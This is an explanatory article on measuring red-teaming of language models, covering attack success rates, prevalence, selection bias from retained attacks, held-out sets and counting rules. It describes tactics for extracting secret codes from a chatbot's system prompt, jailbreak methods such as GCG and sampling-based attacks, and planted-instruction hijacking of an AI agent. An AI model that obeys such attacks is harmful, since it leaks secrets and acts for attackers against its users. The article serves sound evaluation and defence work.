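# Held-out attack sets and nested red-teaming: measuring a model's safety when the attacks were optimised against it

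## Red-teaming, attack success rates and prevalence

Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it methodically, as an adversary would. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a red team as a group of evaluators who search for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. A benchmark uses the same questions for every model, whereas a red team can adapt its attacks to the system it is testing. Red-teaming used to produce mostly qualitative descriptions of vulnerabilities to fix. Evaluators now often summarise the results as a percentage, the attack success rate, and use it to claim that one model is safer than another or that a fix worked. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many such claims fail because the percentages measure different things, or measure them badly.

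The result of a red-teaming test depends heavily on where the attacks came from. Held-out attack sets and nested red-teaming are two ways to keep the evaluators' own search for attacks from distorting that result.

### The terms, in a garden shop

Suppose an online garden shop runs a chatbot built on a language model. The shop has many promotions, each with its own discount code, which it mails to selected customers. Its developers put the codes in the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before any customer writes) and tell the model not to disclose them. Then they hire a contractor to try to make the chatbot reveal the codes.

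The chatbot is the target model, the one whose safety the shop wants to measure. A goal is a harmful outcome the contractor is trying to achieve, and obtaining the tulip code and obtaining the rose code are separate goals. An attack is a message, or a way of changing a message, that she hopes will achieve a goal. For example, she might claim to be the manager, or ask for a poem whose first letters spell the code. Twenty versions of the manager story make up an attack family, and they tend to succeed or fail together. Her attacks are adaptive if she rewrites her messages in response to the chatbot's refusals. Her attack budget is the limit the shop sets on messages, hours or money.

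The measured success rate can also depend heavily on the judge, the person or program that decides whether a reply counts as a failure. A program that searches each reply for the exact code needs little computation but will miss a code spelled backwards. A language model may catch the reversed code but also count an invented one as a leak. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak (an attack that gets round a model's safety training) that succeeded on 24% of goals against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet when a rule-based program judged the replies. With ChatGPT as judge, the figures were 64% and 36%, which reversed the models' ranking.

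The attack success rate is the share of goals achieved under a stated attacker, budget, judge and counting rule. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name is misleading because it sounds like a share of attacks. Suppose the contractor sends 4,000 messages to try to obtain 50 codes, and 22 of the replies contain a code. If those replies include 15 different codes, her attack success rate is 15 out of 50, or 30%, while the share of messages that worked is 22 out of 4,000, or 0.55%. The attack success rate will generally rise if she is allowed more attempts per code.

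### Three quantities under one name

"The assistant fails 30% of the time" could refer to any of three quantities, and the shop would use each for a different decision.

An attack success rate could be the failure rate on one particular list of attacks. The shop has kept 50 messages that worked against last spring's assistant, sends them to the new version, and gets a code back in 20 cases, or 40%. That figure describes those 50 messages. Developers can run the same list after every change to see whether a repair held and which sorts of request still need work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, includes such a list, built around real conversations that OpenAI's existing models were not yet handling well. On the harassment part of the list, GPT-5.5 avoided disallowed output in 82.2% of cases and failed in 17.8%. OpenAI made the list hard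 on purpose because scores on an older set had come close to the ceiling, and it warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic".

It could also be the success rate of a defined attacker, with a defined budget, on fresh goals. The shop gives the contractor 50 codes that she has never worked on, and allows her at most 100 messages and two hours for each. She cannot see the system prompt. She obtains 15 codes, a success rate of 30%. The shop would want this rate when deciding whether the assistant can hold codes at all, or whether it needs a filter on its replies before launch. The rate holds for an attacker of her strength, which hours alone do not specify. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on red-teaming as measurement, compares fifty testers who spend an hour each across many types of attack with five experts who spend ten hours each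 on a single type. Both teams use fifty hours, but their success rates could differ because the large team covers more types of attack and the experts build harder ones.

Testing a model only against known attacks can greatly underestimate how often an adaptive attacker would succeed. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, describes tests of an AI agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent did office tasks in a simulated environment while reading emails and files in which an attacker had planted instructions. The strongest attack already known to the evaluators hijacked it 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against this model on a random subset of the office tasks and scored them on held-out office tasks. The strongest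 new attack succeeded 81% of the time, about seven times as often. The model dates from October 2024, so neither number describes current systems. CAISI also mentions no held-out set for the malicious tasks, so the 81% is more clearly a success rate for new settings than for new malicious goals.

The remaining quantity, prevalence, is the share of real uses in which the failure occurs, for a defined population and period. If the shop's assistant held 200,000 customer conversations in March and gave away a code in 40 of them, the prevalence for that month was 0.02%. The shop needs this number to work out how many complaints to expect and how many staff to assign to them. Prevalence also includes failures involving people who meant no harm, such as a customer who asks whether there are any offers on and receives the tulip code. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, an account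 of the work of Microsoft's AI red team, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) consider harmful output that an innocent user triggers by accident probably worse than the same output obtained deliberately, and complain that most research looks only at deliberate attackers. A low prevalence need not mean a small loss, because one customer who posts a code on a bargain-hunters' forum can cost the shop more than the other 39 leaks together.

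OpenAI estimates prevalence too, by having the new model answer a sample of past user conversations. For GPT-5.5, it estimated that about 0.056% of conversation turns would contain potential violations of the harassment policy, before any safeguards outside the model are applied. The company calls the method experimental and says its biases are sometimes significant. For the same model and category of harm, the failure rate on the hard list was 17.8%, about 300 times the estimate for something like ordinary use, though the first figure counts test cases and the second counts conversation turns. OpenAI's list thus gave a far higher failure rate than it would be in real use, while CAISI found that known attacks succeeded far less often than an adaptive attacker did. No fixed factor converts a failure rate on a list into either prevalence or an adaptive attacker's success rate.

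### Existence proof and measurement

Suppose the contractor's 300th message, which asks for a poem, gets the assistant to reveal the tulip code. This disproves any claim that the assistant never reveals a code, and the developers can start on a fix the same afternoon. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red-teaming a kind of "existence proof", and they don't require every exercise to produce a measurement.

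The contractor's success does not establish a rate, because a rate needs a population of attempts and a rule for sampling from it. She reached message 300 by following up whatever had nearly worked, and she stopped when an attack succeeded. Her report would be the same whether the assistant leaked codes to half of all such poems or to one in a thousand. Language models also vary their replies between runs, so the same message might fail tomorrow. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that a red team that has found a harmful response does not know how likely the prompt, or others like it, are to produce it again. Repeating a prompt can measure part of this. When the Microsoft team tested an image generator for gender bias, it sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand, which gives a rate for each prompt tested but not for prompts that nobody wrote.

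There is another reason not to read too much into a single successful attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental work according to which, for any output a language model has a non-zero probability of producing, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it. If that is right, a patient enough attacker can succeed at least once against nearly any model, so a single success is little evidence of which model is safer. Models differ in how much the attacker has to spend. Bullwinkel and colleagues hold that security work should aim to raise that cost, ideally well above what the attacker stands to gain. Evaluators can observe the cost by fixing a budget and counting how many goals the attacker achieves within it.

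A search that finds no failures proves even less than one that finds some. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that failing to identify risks does not mean the risks are low, particularly when the red team had little access or few resources, and that results depend on the team's composition, its instructions and the number of attack rounds. Microsoft's planning guide tells developers that red-teaming "is not a replacement for systematic measurement". The company's own red team passes the issues it finds to the Responsible AI Measurement Team, which evaluates how much of a threat they pose.

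### The probabilistic threat model

To turn red-teaming into measurement, evaluators have to say what they are estimating. Chouldechova and colleagues propose that evaluators specify a probabilistic threat model with three parts, (s, 𝒟, 𝒞).

The success criterion, s, takes a response and a goal and returns 1 if the response is the undesirable behaviour and 0 if not. It stands for the verdict of an ideal expert applying the stated policy. Evaluators use an imperfect judge, J, in its place. In the shop example, s is 1 if a customer could buy something with what the assistant revealed, and J is the program that looks for the exact code.

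The goal distribution, 𝒟, covers all the goals that the claim is about, with their relative weights. The shop might choose every promotion it will run next year, weighted equally. Evaluators test only a finite list of goals, D, and hope that it represents 𝒟, but the list can fail to do so in basic ways. For example, Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten test prompts that an earlier jailbreak study had classed as prohibited political activities. Compliance would have clearly broken OpenAI's policy in one case, while seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. The earlier study's highest success rates on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, over 80%, were in this category.

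The conditions, 𝒞, set out what the attacker may do and know: how many messages she can send, how much time she has, whether she sees the system prompt, and whether she can practise on the target model itself.

With these in place, the quantity to estimate is the probability that an attacker working under 𝒞 achieves a goal drawn at random from 𝒟, with s deciding what counts. In the simplest case, where each goal gets one response from the model L, it is

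α = P[ s(L(P); P) = 1 ], with P drawn from 𝒟,

where P is the request that expresses the goal. The attack success rate from an experiment is an estimate of α. It can miss through bad luck in the draw of goals, and also through a poor judge or an unrepresentative list, which a larger sample does not cure.

The framework also separates building an attack from scoring it. An attack method takes a model L₀, a set of goals D₀ and a judge J₀, and produces a set of attacks. Evaluators then score those attacks using a model L, goals D and a judge J. The model, goals and judge may each be the same in both steps or different, and published rates come from many different combinations.

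If the contractor practises on another shop's chatbot before attacking this one, L₀ and L differ, and researchers call this a transfer attack. (Chouldechova and colleagues also use "transfer" for a test on unseen goals.) If she practises on the tulip code and the shop scores her on the same code, D₀ and D are the same, and the result is "in-sample". Her winning message may depend on some quirk of the tulip promotion and fail for roses. If J₀ and J are the same, her messages can end up exploiting the judge. For example, if the judge accepts anything shaped like a code, a search will readily settle on prompts that make the assistant invent codes.

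There is some evidence on this last danger from tests on Llama 2 chat models with 100 harmful requests. Chouldechova and colleagues let either the final judge or a separate scoring model pick the most promising of many responses, and the success rate was only modestly lower with the separate scorer. But the original study had trained that scorer in the same way as the judge, on different data from the same source, so the two probably share many mistakes. A human judge, or a program built differently, would have provided a harder test.

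### The problem with kept attacks

Red-teamers keep attacks that succeed, and these tend to become tests. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Red Teaming* (2023) includes a Microsoft case study in which examples from weekly red-teaming sprints served as seeds for large measurement datasets. An attack that stays in a test set because it succeeded against some model is a retained case. When evaluators run a list of retained cases and report the share that succeed, the percentage depends on the target model's safety, the strength of the attacks and the selection itself, since the attacks that failed never reached the list. Nobody can separate these effects using the percentage alone. The shop's 40% on its old list is consistent with the contractor's 30% on fresh codes and the 0.02% among customers in March, but it would be equally consistent with very different values for both. A held-out attack set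 addresses this by using attacks or goals that played no part in the search, in training the model or in choosing between versions. Nested red-teaming runs the entire search on one set of goals and scores the resulting attacker on a separate set not used in the search.

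## How keeping successful attacks distorts the measured rate

Suppose the garden shop's contractor writes 10,000 messages, sends each one to the chatbot once, and keeps the ones that obtain a code. Her list has a 100% success rate because she dropped every message that failed. If she sends the same list to the same chatbot the next day, some messages will fail, even though the chatbot hasn't changed. The new success rate will still be higher than the rate for all 10,000 messages.

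### The retest formula

Let p_i be the probability that message i gets a code on any one attempt. The pool rate, E[p], is the average of p_i over all the messages she wrote. She would have measured this rate if she had kept every message.

A message with a 50% chance of working is fifty times as likely to reach her list as a message with a 1% chance. Strong messages are therefore overrepresented on the list, in proportion to p_i, and each of them works again with probability p_i. To average p over the list is to weight each p by itself:

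retest rate = E[p²] / E[p] = E[p] + Var(p) / E[p]

Var(p), the variance of p, measures how much the messages differ in strength. If every message had the same 5% chance of working, the variance would be zero, the messages on the list would have succeeded by luck, and the retest rate would be 5%. If 5% of the messages always worked and the rest never did, luck would play no part and the retest rate would be 100%.

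Real attacks fall in between. Stanford AIMS Lab uses a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, to describe how success chances vary between prompts, and cites research in which many prompts have almost no chance of working on a single attempt. Beta(0.2, 3.8) has that shape, with a mean of 0.2 / (0.2 + 3.8), or 5%. With this distribution, about 55% of the contractor's messages would work less than one time in a hundred, and fewer than 1% would work more than half the time. For any Beta(a, b), the retest rate after k successes in a row is (a + k) / (a + b + k), which gives the following figures for her 10,000 messages.

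| Rule for keeping a message | Messages kept | Expected success on the next attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 10,000 | 5% |
| One success | 500 | 24% |
| Two successes in a row | 120 | 37% |
| Three successes in a row | 44 | 46% |

Red-teamers have good reason to keep only attacks that succeed repeatedly, since developers can't do much with an attack they can't reproduce. But a stricter rule makes the list of kept attacks less representative of the pool they came from.

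Readers of the table can make two mistakes. The first is to test a repair on the kept messages. If the developers announce a repair that does nothing, and the shop checks it by rerunning the 500 kept messages, successes will fall from 500 to about 120, and the repair will seem to have stopped three quarters of the attacks. This is the winner's curse: whatever scored best in a noisy comparison tends to score lower when measured again. It also affects model rankings. In *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), the model that came first on one half of a benchmark's tasks scored on average 2.4 percentage points lower on the other half.

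The other mistake is to take the 24% as the chatbot's failure rate. The shop could run each of the 500 messages a thousand times and get a very precise 24%, but that would still be almost five times the pool rate. Reruns remove the luck from the result, but the messages are still unusually strong.

### Attack strength, model safety and fit

An attack can have a high p because it is a strong attack, because the target model is weak, or because this attack happens to suit this model. To separate the three, it helps to work in log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p). Log-odds are 0 when p is 50%, about −3 when p is 5% and about +3 when p is 95%. For attack i and model m, write

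log-odds(p_im) = a_i − s_m + f_im

where a_i is the strength of the attack against models in general, s_m is the safety of the model against attacks in general, and f_im is the fit between the two.

The strength and safety terms come from item response theory, the statistics of exam questions. Stanford AIMS Lab treats an attack as a question and resisting it as a correct answer, so attack strength corresponds to the question's difficulty and model safety to a student's ability. The fit term corresponds to what test designers call differential item functioning. *Intervention*, another chapter of the same Stanford AIMS Lab textbook, defines this as two groups of models with equal ability having different chances of getting the same item right. Suppose the shop's chatbot and a rival's are equally safe overall, but the shop's model saw hardly any verse in its safety training. The request for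 a poem would then have a positive fit with the shop's chatbot.

Results from only one model are not enough to tell these terms apart, because the success rate depends only on their sum. If the contractor's messages succeed half the time, the log-odds are 0. That could mean attacks of strength 3 against a model of safety 3, with no fit. It could also mean attacks of strength 1 against a model of safety 1, also with no fit, or attacks of strength 1 that fit a model of safety 3 by 2.

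Running the attacks on another model helps, but less than one might expect. For a given attack, the difference in log-odds between models A and B is

(s_B − s_A) + (f_iA − f_iB)

and the attack's strength has dropped out. Suppose the contractor tuned all her attacks on A, and that they succeed 50% of the time on A and 18% of the time on B, a difference of about 1.5. B might be safer by 1.5. Or the two models might be equally safe, with attacks that fit A by 1.5. A could even be the safer model by 1, if the attacks fit it by 2.5. Adding models C, D and E to the test does not settle the matter, because every attack in the set still has A's fit built into it. What settles it is attacks that nobody tuned on either model. Their fit will favour A in some cases and B in others, and over many attacks it should roughly cancel.

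A kept attack that succeeds looks better than the average candidate for up to three reasons: luck, general difficulty (a high a_i) and model-specific fit (a high f_im). Each shows up in different data.

The shop can check how much luck contributed by sending each kept message to the same chatbot several more times. In the Beta example, the fall from 100% to 24% was entirely due to luck. Rerunning the messages will not reveal a mistake that the judge makes every time, such as counting invented codes as real.

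Measuring general difficulty requires models that had no part in the selection. The shop would send these models the kept messages and a random sample of the ones the contractor discarded. If the kept messages succeed more often than the discarded ones on these models too, they are strong attacks in general.

Fit is the extra success that attacks have on the model they came from, beyond what the attacks' strength and the model's safety predict. Estimating it takes a grid of results from several models and several attacks. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a medical safety benchmark for Japanese language models, has such a grid. It kept only the harmful questions that at least two of five model families refused, which might have favoured the families that did the filtering. To check, the paper subtracted each model's average and each question's average from every score, then tested whether the remainder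 was higher on questions that had passed the filter of the model's own family. It also made a simpler comparison, in which only two of the five families, Claude and GPT, scored well above the comparison group, and concluded that there was no systematic advantage. The subtraction is the better check, because Claude and GPT models might have scored well on any set of questions.

### Two models and one list

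When the shop reran the 50 messages that had worked against last spring's assistant, 40% of them worked against the new version. This drop alone doesn't show that the new version is safer, because the messages were selected for having worked against the old one.

In a hypothetical comparison, someone runs the same 10,000 prompts on last spring's assistant (A) and the new version (B). Each prompt always gives the same result on a given model, so chance doesn't affect the results.

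| | B fails | B holds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fails | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| A holds | 300 | 9,200 | 9,500 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Each version fails on 500 prompts, or 5%, so they are equally safe on this pool. If the shop keeps only A's failures, A fails on all 500 and B on 200, giving failure rates of 100% and 40%. If it keeps only B's failures, the rates are reversed. The shop would therefore have measured the same 40% if the new version were no safer than the old one and only failed on different prompts.

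If the two versions failed independently, B would fail on about 25 of A's 500 failures, which matches its average failure rate of 5%. B actually fails on 200 of them, or 40%, so some of these prompts are strong against both versions. The other 300 work against A but not B, and they account for the gap between B's 40% failure rate on these prompts and A's 100%.

Selection can also make the safer model look worse. Suppose the new version fails on only 300 prompts, 150 of which it shares with the old one. If both are tested only on the new version's failures, the new version's failure rate is 100% and the old one's is 50%, even though the old version fails on 200 more prompts in the full pool. This could easily happen, because developers tend to red-team the model they are about to release and then run the resulting attacks on its predecessors and competitors. Keeping every prompt on which either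 version failed treats the two alike, but the measured rates are still far above those for the pool.

### Controlled evidence from 18 models

Measuring this distortion directly requires repeating the same selection many times, each time with a different model. The most systematic attempt is an older study of ordinary language tasks. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used 18 models in turn as the "adversary" that selects which test questions to keep from four datasets. MNLI and SNLI test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, and Cosmos QA and SocialIQA are multiple-choice tests of common sense.

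Their filter was an algorithm called AFLite. It takes the adversary's internal representation of each question, trains many simple classifiers on random parts of a training set, and uses them to predict the answers to the test questions. If enough classifiers get a question right, AFLite removes it as easy. It repeats this until little is left to remove. For most adversaries, the first round removed more than half of the test questions. Phang and colleagues then scored all 18 models on each of the filtered sets.

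Accuracy fell for nearly every model, and it generally fell further when the adversary was stronger. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test. After filtering with the strongest adversary, a version of DeBERTa, no model scored above 45%, and guessing would get about a third right. The drop was smaller on the two common-sense tests, where most models stayed well above chance. The models were the same in both measurements, so a reader who saw only the filtered scores would have a poor idea of how well they handled the task.

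The ranking of the models also depended on which adversary had filtered the set, even excluding cases where a model was tested on a set filtered by its own kind. The distortion was greatest on MNLI and SNLI. On the common-sense tests, stronger models still tended to score higher, though the exact order varied. Some of this variation is noise, because once all the models score between 35% and 45%, a few lucky answers can move a model several places. Phang and colleagues accept that stronger filtering should make rankings more random.

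When a model took a test filtered by a model with the same pretrained base, it almost always fell several places in the ranking, and it never rose. The exceptions were the weakest models, which had no room to fall. Noise does not explain these drops, because Phang and colleagues trained the models they scored separately from the ones they used for filtering, and they averaged over repeated runs. The scored and filtering models shared only their pretrained base, so this looks like fit in the sense of f_im, extending to relatives of the model that did the selecting. A red team that tunes its attacks on one version of a model should expect a similar drop when it tests the next version built on the same base.

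Five people had labelled each test question in MNLI and SNLI, and the stronger the adversary used to filter the questions, the less those people agreed about the ones that were kept. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these questions were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. Whatever the reason, the filtered tests compared models largely on questions whose answers people disputed. Red-teaming may have the same problem, because a borderline request that half of reviewers would permit is easier to get past a model than a plainly prohibited one.

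These experiments used models with between 45 million and 1.5 billion parameters, mostly trained to classify text, and the questions were not attacks. The size of the effects may therefore be quite different for a modern chatbot under attack. Phang and colleagues also ran a smaller test that is closer to red-teaming. For the ANLI dataset, people tried to write sentences that a model would get wrong, and the model answered as they wrote. In two of the three rounds, that model was RoBERTa-Large. Most other models scored at about chance on those rounds, and RoBERTa-Large scored clearly below it. If the sentences had only been difficult, RoBERTa-Large would have scored at about chance too, so its lower score suggests that the writers had found sentences that misled this model in particular. But the test included only two of the models that writers had targeted, and Phang and colleagues draw no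 strong conclusion.

### Benchmarks with a filter inside

Some well-known benchmarks include enough information to estimate how much their filters mattered. One is TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tempt a model to repeat popular misconceptions. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote questions that they expected some people to answer falsely, and tried them on the largest version of GPT-3 with a particular question-answering prompt. They dropped the questions that the model consistently answered correctly, which left 437. Using what they had learned, they then wrote another 380 without testing them on the model.

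Lin and colleagues report each model's average truth score on all the questions and on the unfiltered ones, so we can calculate the score on the filtered questions. The table shows the scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Unfiltered questions | Filtered questions (calculated) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B, the prompt used for filtering | 28.4 | 14.4 | 14.0 |
| GPT-3 175B, a prompt that encourages truthful answers | 59.5 | 57.8 | 1.7 |
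| GPT-3 6.7B | 25.8 | 21.7 | 4.1 |
| GPT-J 6B | 28.7 | 23.8 | 4.9 |

The largest GPT-3 and GPT-J score almost the same on the unfiltered questions. On the filtered questions, GPT-3 is more than nine points behind because Lin and colleagues picked those questions for its failures. GPT-J and the smaller GPT-3 also score four or five points lower on the filtered questions than on the unfiltered ones, which suggests that the filtered questions are somewhat harder in general. The remaining nine points or so of the largest GPT-3's drop come from the selection of questions it failed, and perhaps partly from chance.

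The fit seems to have been to the model and its prompt together. When Lin and colleagues gave the same GPT-3 each of five other prompts, the gap shrank to between 1.7 and 7.5 points. So changing only the system prompt might make attacks that a contractor tuned on the old one much less successful, and the shop could mistake this for a general gain in safety.

The filter also affected one of the paper's main findings, that larger models were less truthful. Over the whole benchmark, GPT-3's score falls with each increase in model size. On the unfiltered questions, the largest version does slightly better than the next largest, though both still do worse than the two smallest. Lin and colleagues knew the filter might distort this finding and checked for it. When they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, the large models did well, so odd phrasing was probably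 not the cause. Paraphrasing the questions hardly changed the scores. Their general finding therefore looks sound, although the filter exaggerated how badly the largest GPT-3 did. The comparison between filtered and unfiltered questions is only approximate, because Lin and colleagues wrote the unfiltered ones after studying GPT-3's mistakes and did not assign questions to the two groups at random.

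*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level academic questions. Phan and colleagues had several leading models try each question before it could be submitted, and rejected it if the models could answer it. After more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions that the models had failed went on to human reviewers. At publication, GPT-4o scored 2.7% on the exam and o1 scored 8.0%. Phan and colleagues say that the low scores are partly by design, and they attribute scores above zero to randomness in the models' answers. This is the retest formula applied in the other direction, because some questions got in when a model failed them by chance. Phan and colleagues also warn against reading small changes near zero as progress. GPT-4o's score therefore does not mean that it could answer only 2.7% of the questions that experts might think of.

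Choosing questions because models failed them does not necessarily fit the set closely to those models. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) started with 2,665 questions about Taiwan and published only the 1,696 that at least one of seven models got wrong. The seven models' average score fell 15.3 points, from 73.2% on the full set to 57.9% on the published one. Qwen3.8-27B, which was not used in the selection, fell 13 points, from 72.0% to 59.0%, so it must have answered about 95% of the discarded questions correctly. Most of the seven models' drop therefore came from the published questions being harder in general, which leaves only about two points for luck and fit to those models.

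The contrast with TruthfulQA probably comes from how the questions were chosen. The filtered half of TruthfulQA was selected using one model's failures, so the test reflected any peculiarities of that model. The Taiwanese benchmark used seven models and removed a question only if all seven answered it correctly. Attacks that a red team tunes on a single target are more like TruthfulQA's filtered questions.

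### The case for selecting on failure

Despite this distortion, people select for successful attacks mainly because an unselected test can be nearly useless for comparing good models. In the example with 10,000 prompts, neither version failed on 9,200 of them. A team that could run only 100 prompts, drawn at random, would expect about five failures from each version, and couldn't tell whether a small difference between them was due to safety or luck. Phan and colleagues had a similar motive. Leading models already scored over 90% on popular benchmarks such as MMLU, which left little room to see an improvement (often called headroom).

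A good test also needs items on which models differ, a property called discrimination. An attack that every model resists or that defeats every model does not help to rank them. Stanford AIMS Lab argues that 100 attacks chosen near a model's breaking point measure its robustness far more precisely than 100 chosen at random.

*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) applies both ideas to tests of safety, security and privacy. It reports that existing safety tests had reached average scores of 97.5% in one collection and at least 99% in another, so they barely distinguished between models. Its system writes new test items and uses three separate groups of models to choose and apply them. For the safety test, a language model writes harmful requests based on documented AI incidents. A "steering panel" of small models answers them, and the results guide the next round of writing. An "evaluation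 panel" then answers all the candidates, and the system scores each one for difficulty and separability. Difficulty is the share of the panel that fails. Separability is p(1 − p), where p here is the share that succeeds, so it is highest when half the panel fails and zero when all the models do the same. The system favours items that score well on both and differ from one another and from older tests. A "testing panel" of models that took no part in choosing the items then answers the selected ones, and the published scores are for these models.

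The selection did make the models easier to tell apart. The gap between the best and worst models was 14 points on the older safety tests and almost 48 points on the new one. Deniz and colleagues also compared their selected items with random draws from the same candidates. On safety, 85% of pairs of models differed by more than one percentage point with the random draws, compared with 94% with the selected items. On a test of made-up facts, the improvement was smaller, from 82% to 86%. The random draws were probably more informative than an unselected set would have been, because the steering panel had already pushed the candidates towards difficulty.

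Llama 3.3-70B responded safely to 93.8% of the older safety prompts and 51.7% of the new ones. The lower figure does not mean that the model would respond unsafely to about half of the harmful requests it receives, because the system chose prompts on which models tend to fail and to disagree. It is better evidence that Llama was less safe on these prompts than GPT-5, which responded safely to 96.9% of them.

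Deniz and colleagues also report that their rankings hardly depended on the steering panel. When they replaced its small open models with stronger commercial ones and generated the safety test again, the two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.93, where 1 means an identical order. Phang and colleagues found unstable rankings, and there are good reasons why the results might differ. In Deniz and colleagues' system, the models being scored had not chosen the items, several model families shared the choice, and the system looked for disagreement as well as failure. But the swap was also an easier test than the one Phang and colleagues ran, because it changed only the panel that guided the writing. The evaluation panel, which made the final choice of items, stayed the same. The evaluation and testing panels also both contain Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, although in different versions. These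 families do not appear to have faced a uniform penalty, since Llama 3.3-70B came last on safety but Qwen 3.5-27B came third of the 14 models in the main comparison.

A test that keeps only successful attacks can therefore rank models well, provided that the attacks were not selected for succeeding against any of the models being ranked, but it cannot measure how often any of those models fails outside the test.

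### When the search creates its own candidates

The calculations so far have assumed a pool of candidates that existed before testing began, like the 10,000 messages the contractor wrote and then sent. Such a pool has a true pool rate, which the shop could measure by going back to the discarded messages.

An adaptive attacker has no such pool, because each reply influences what she writes next. Suppose the contractor's first 100 messages are stories about being the manager, and one of them works. She then notices that requests for poems get past the chatbot more easily and sends 100 of them, of which 30 work. Her success rate over the 200 messages is 15.5%. If she had stopped after the first 100, it would have been 1%, and if she sent another 1,000 requests for poems, it would approach 30%. The chatbot's measured failure rate therefore depends on when she had her idea and how long she exploited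 it, even though the chatbot itself never changed.

Another contractor might never think of poems and might find a weakness to prompts in Welsh instead. Her attempts wouldn't be among the first contractor's discarded attempts, so retesting those can't produce a rate that covers both contractors. Even in *Humanity's Last Exam*, the questions depended slightly on how models had answered earlier versions, because Phan and colleagues encouraged contributors to alter a question, for instance by changing the number of answer choices, when a model reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

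Adaptive search also rules out the standard statistical correction. Stanford AIMS Lab explains that a plain average over items is biased when some were more likely to be selected than others, and that evaluators can correct for this by giving more weight to the items that were less likely to be selected. This works well for computerised exams that adapt to the student, because the program's rules determine how likely each question was to be selected. It doesn't work for the contractor's attacks, because nobody knows how likely she was to think of poems. If she also tries several attack methods and reports only the most successful one, she adds another round of selection on top of the search.

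The shop can still repeat the whole search with several contractors, each starting afresh, and score them on codes they had not practised on. What the rate means then no longer depends on which messages any one contractor happened to write and keep.

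## Choosing which rate to estimate

Before the contractor sends her first message, the shop should put in writing what the rate from the search will describe. A red-team log usually yields several percentages, and a team that chooses among them afterwards will be tempted to pick the one that suits it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, a guide to testing protections against misuse, also puts this step first. Developers state what their safeguards must achieve, which threat actors they considered and what they are assuming, and they gather evidence only two steps later.

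### What to write down

The plan needs seven entries:

- the claim that the number will support, such as "the assistant can hold discount codes without a filter on its replies"
- the population of goals, and how the team will draw test goals from it
- the attacker's access and knowledge, including whether she can practise on the target model
- the attack budget, per goal and in total
- the stopping rule for each goal and for the whole campaign
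- the success criterion, and the judge who will apply it
- the counting rule, which turns a log of attempts into one percentage

The claim comes first because the other entries depend on it. For example, a claim about accidental leaks to ordinary customers requires a prevalence estimate instead of an attack test.

Weighting all attack goals equally can hide large differences in risk. In its hijacking tests, CAISI measured an average success rate of 57% across five malicious tasks. That average weighted sending a harmless email the same as stealing a user's largest files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. Running a malicious script was dangerous and often succeeded, while file theft succeeded much less often. A team can report each task separately or weight the tasks by the damage they would do, but it should choose before it sees which tasks succeed.

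The stopping rule can change the result several-fold. Suppose every message has a 1% chance of obtaining a code, and the contractor moves on as soon as she has one. If the shop divides successes by messages for each code and then averages over the codes, it will get about 4.7%, because a code obtained on the second message counts as 50%. Dividing all successes by all messages would give about 1%. Stopping at the first success does not bias the share of codes obtained within 100 messages, since further successes on the same code would not change that share.

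### How the counting rule changes the quantity

Suppose the contractor tries three kinds of message, each once for each of 50 codes. She gets 10 codes with the manager story, 8 with the poem and 6 with a request in Welsh. She gets some codes with more than one kind of message, so the total is 18 different codes.

| Counting rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of messages that work | 24 of 150 | 16% |
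| Best single kind of message | 10 of 50 | 20% |
| Any of the three kinds | 18 of 50 | 36% |

Chouldechova and colleagues compared definitions and found that researchers have published both of the last two rates under the name "Top-1". The 20% is also subject to the winner's curse, because the shop picked the best kind of message using the same 50 codes that produced that figure.

One published comparison used very different counting rules for two attacks. Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that their jailbreak, Generation Exploitation, succeeded on 89% of harmful requests against Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for an established method called GCG. GCG searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to the request. The researchers ran it for 500 steps on each request and then sampled a single reply. Generation Exploitation instead varies the settings that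 control how the model picks its words. The researchers sampled eight replies at each of 49 settings, or 392 replies per request, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one for the judge.

The 31% therefore estimates how often one reply is harmful, while the 89% is close to an estimate of how often at least one reply in 392 is. If each reply has an independent probability p of being harmful, the probability of at least one success in K replies is

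1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 0.01 and K = 392, this is about 0.98, so a request that the model fulfils once in a hundred times would almost always count as a success for Generation Exploitation, but only 1% of the time for GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison, which would credit GCG with a success if any of 392 of the 500 strings it produced during optimisation worked. Without that comparison, the published figures don't establish which method is better.

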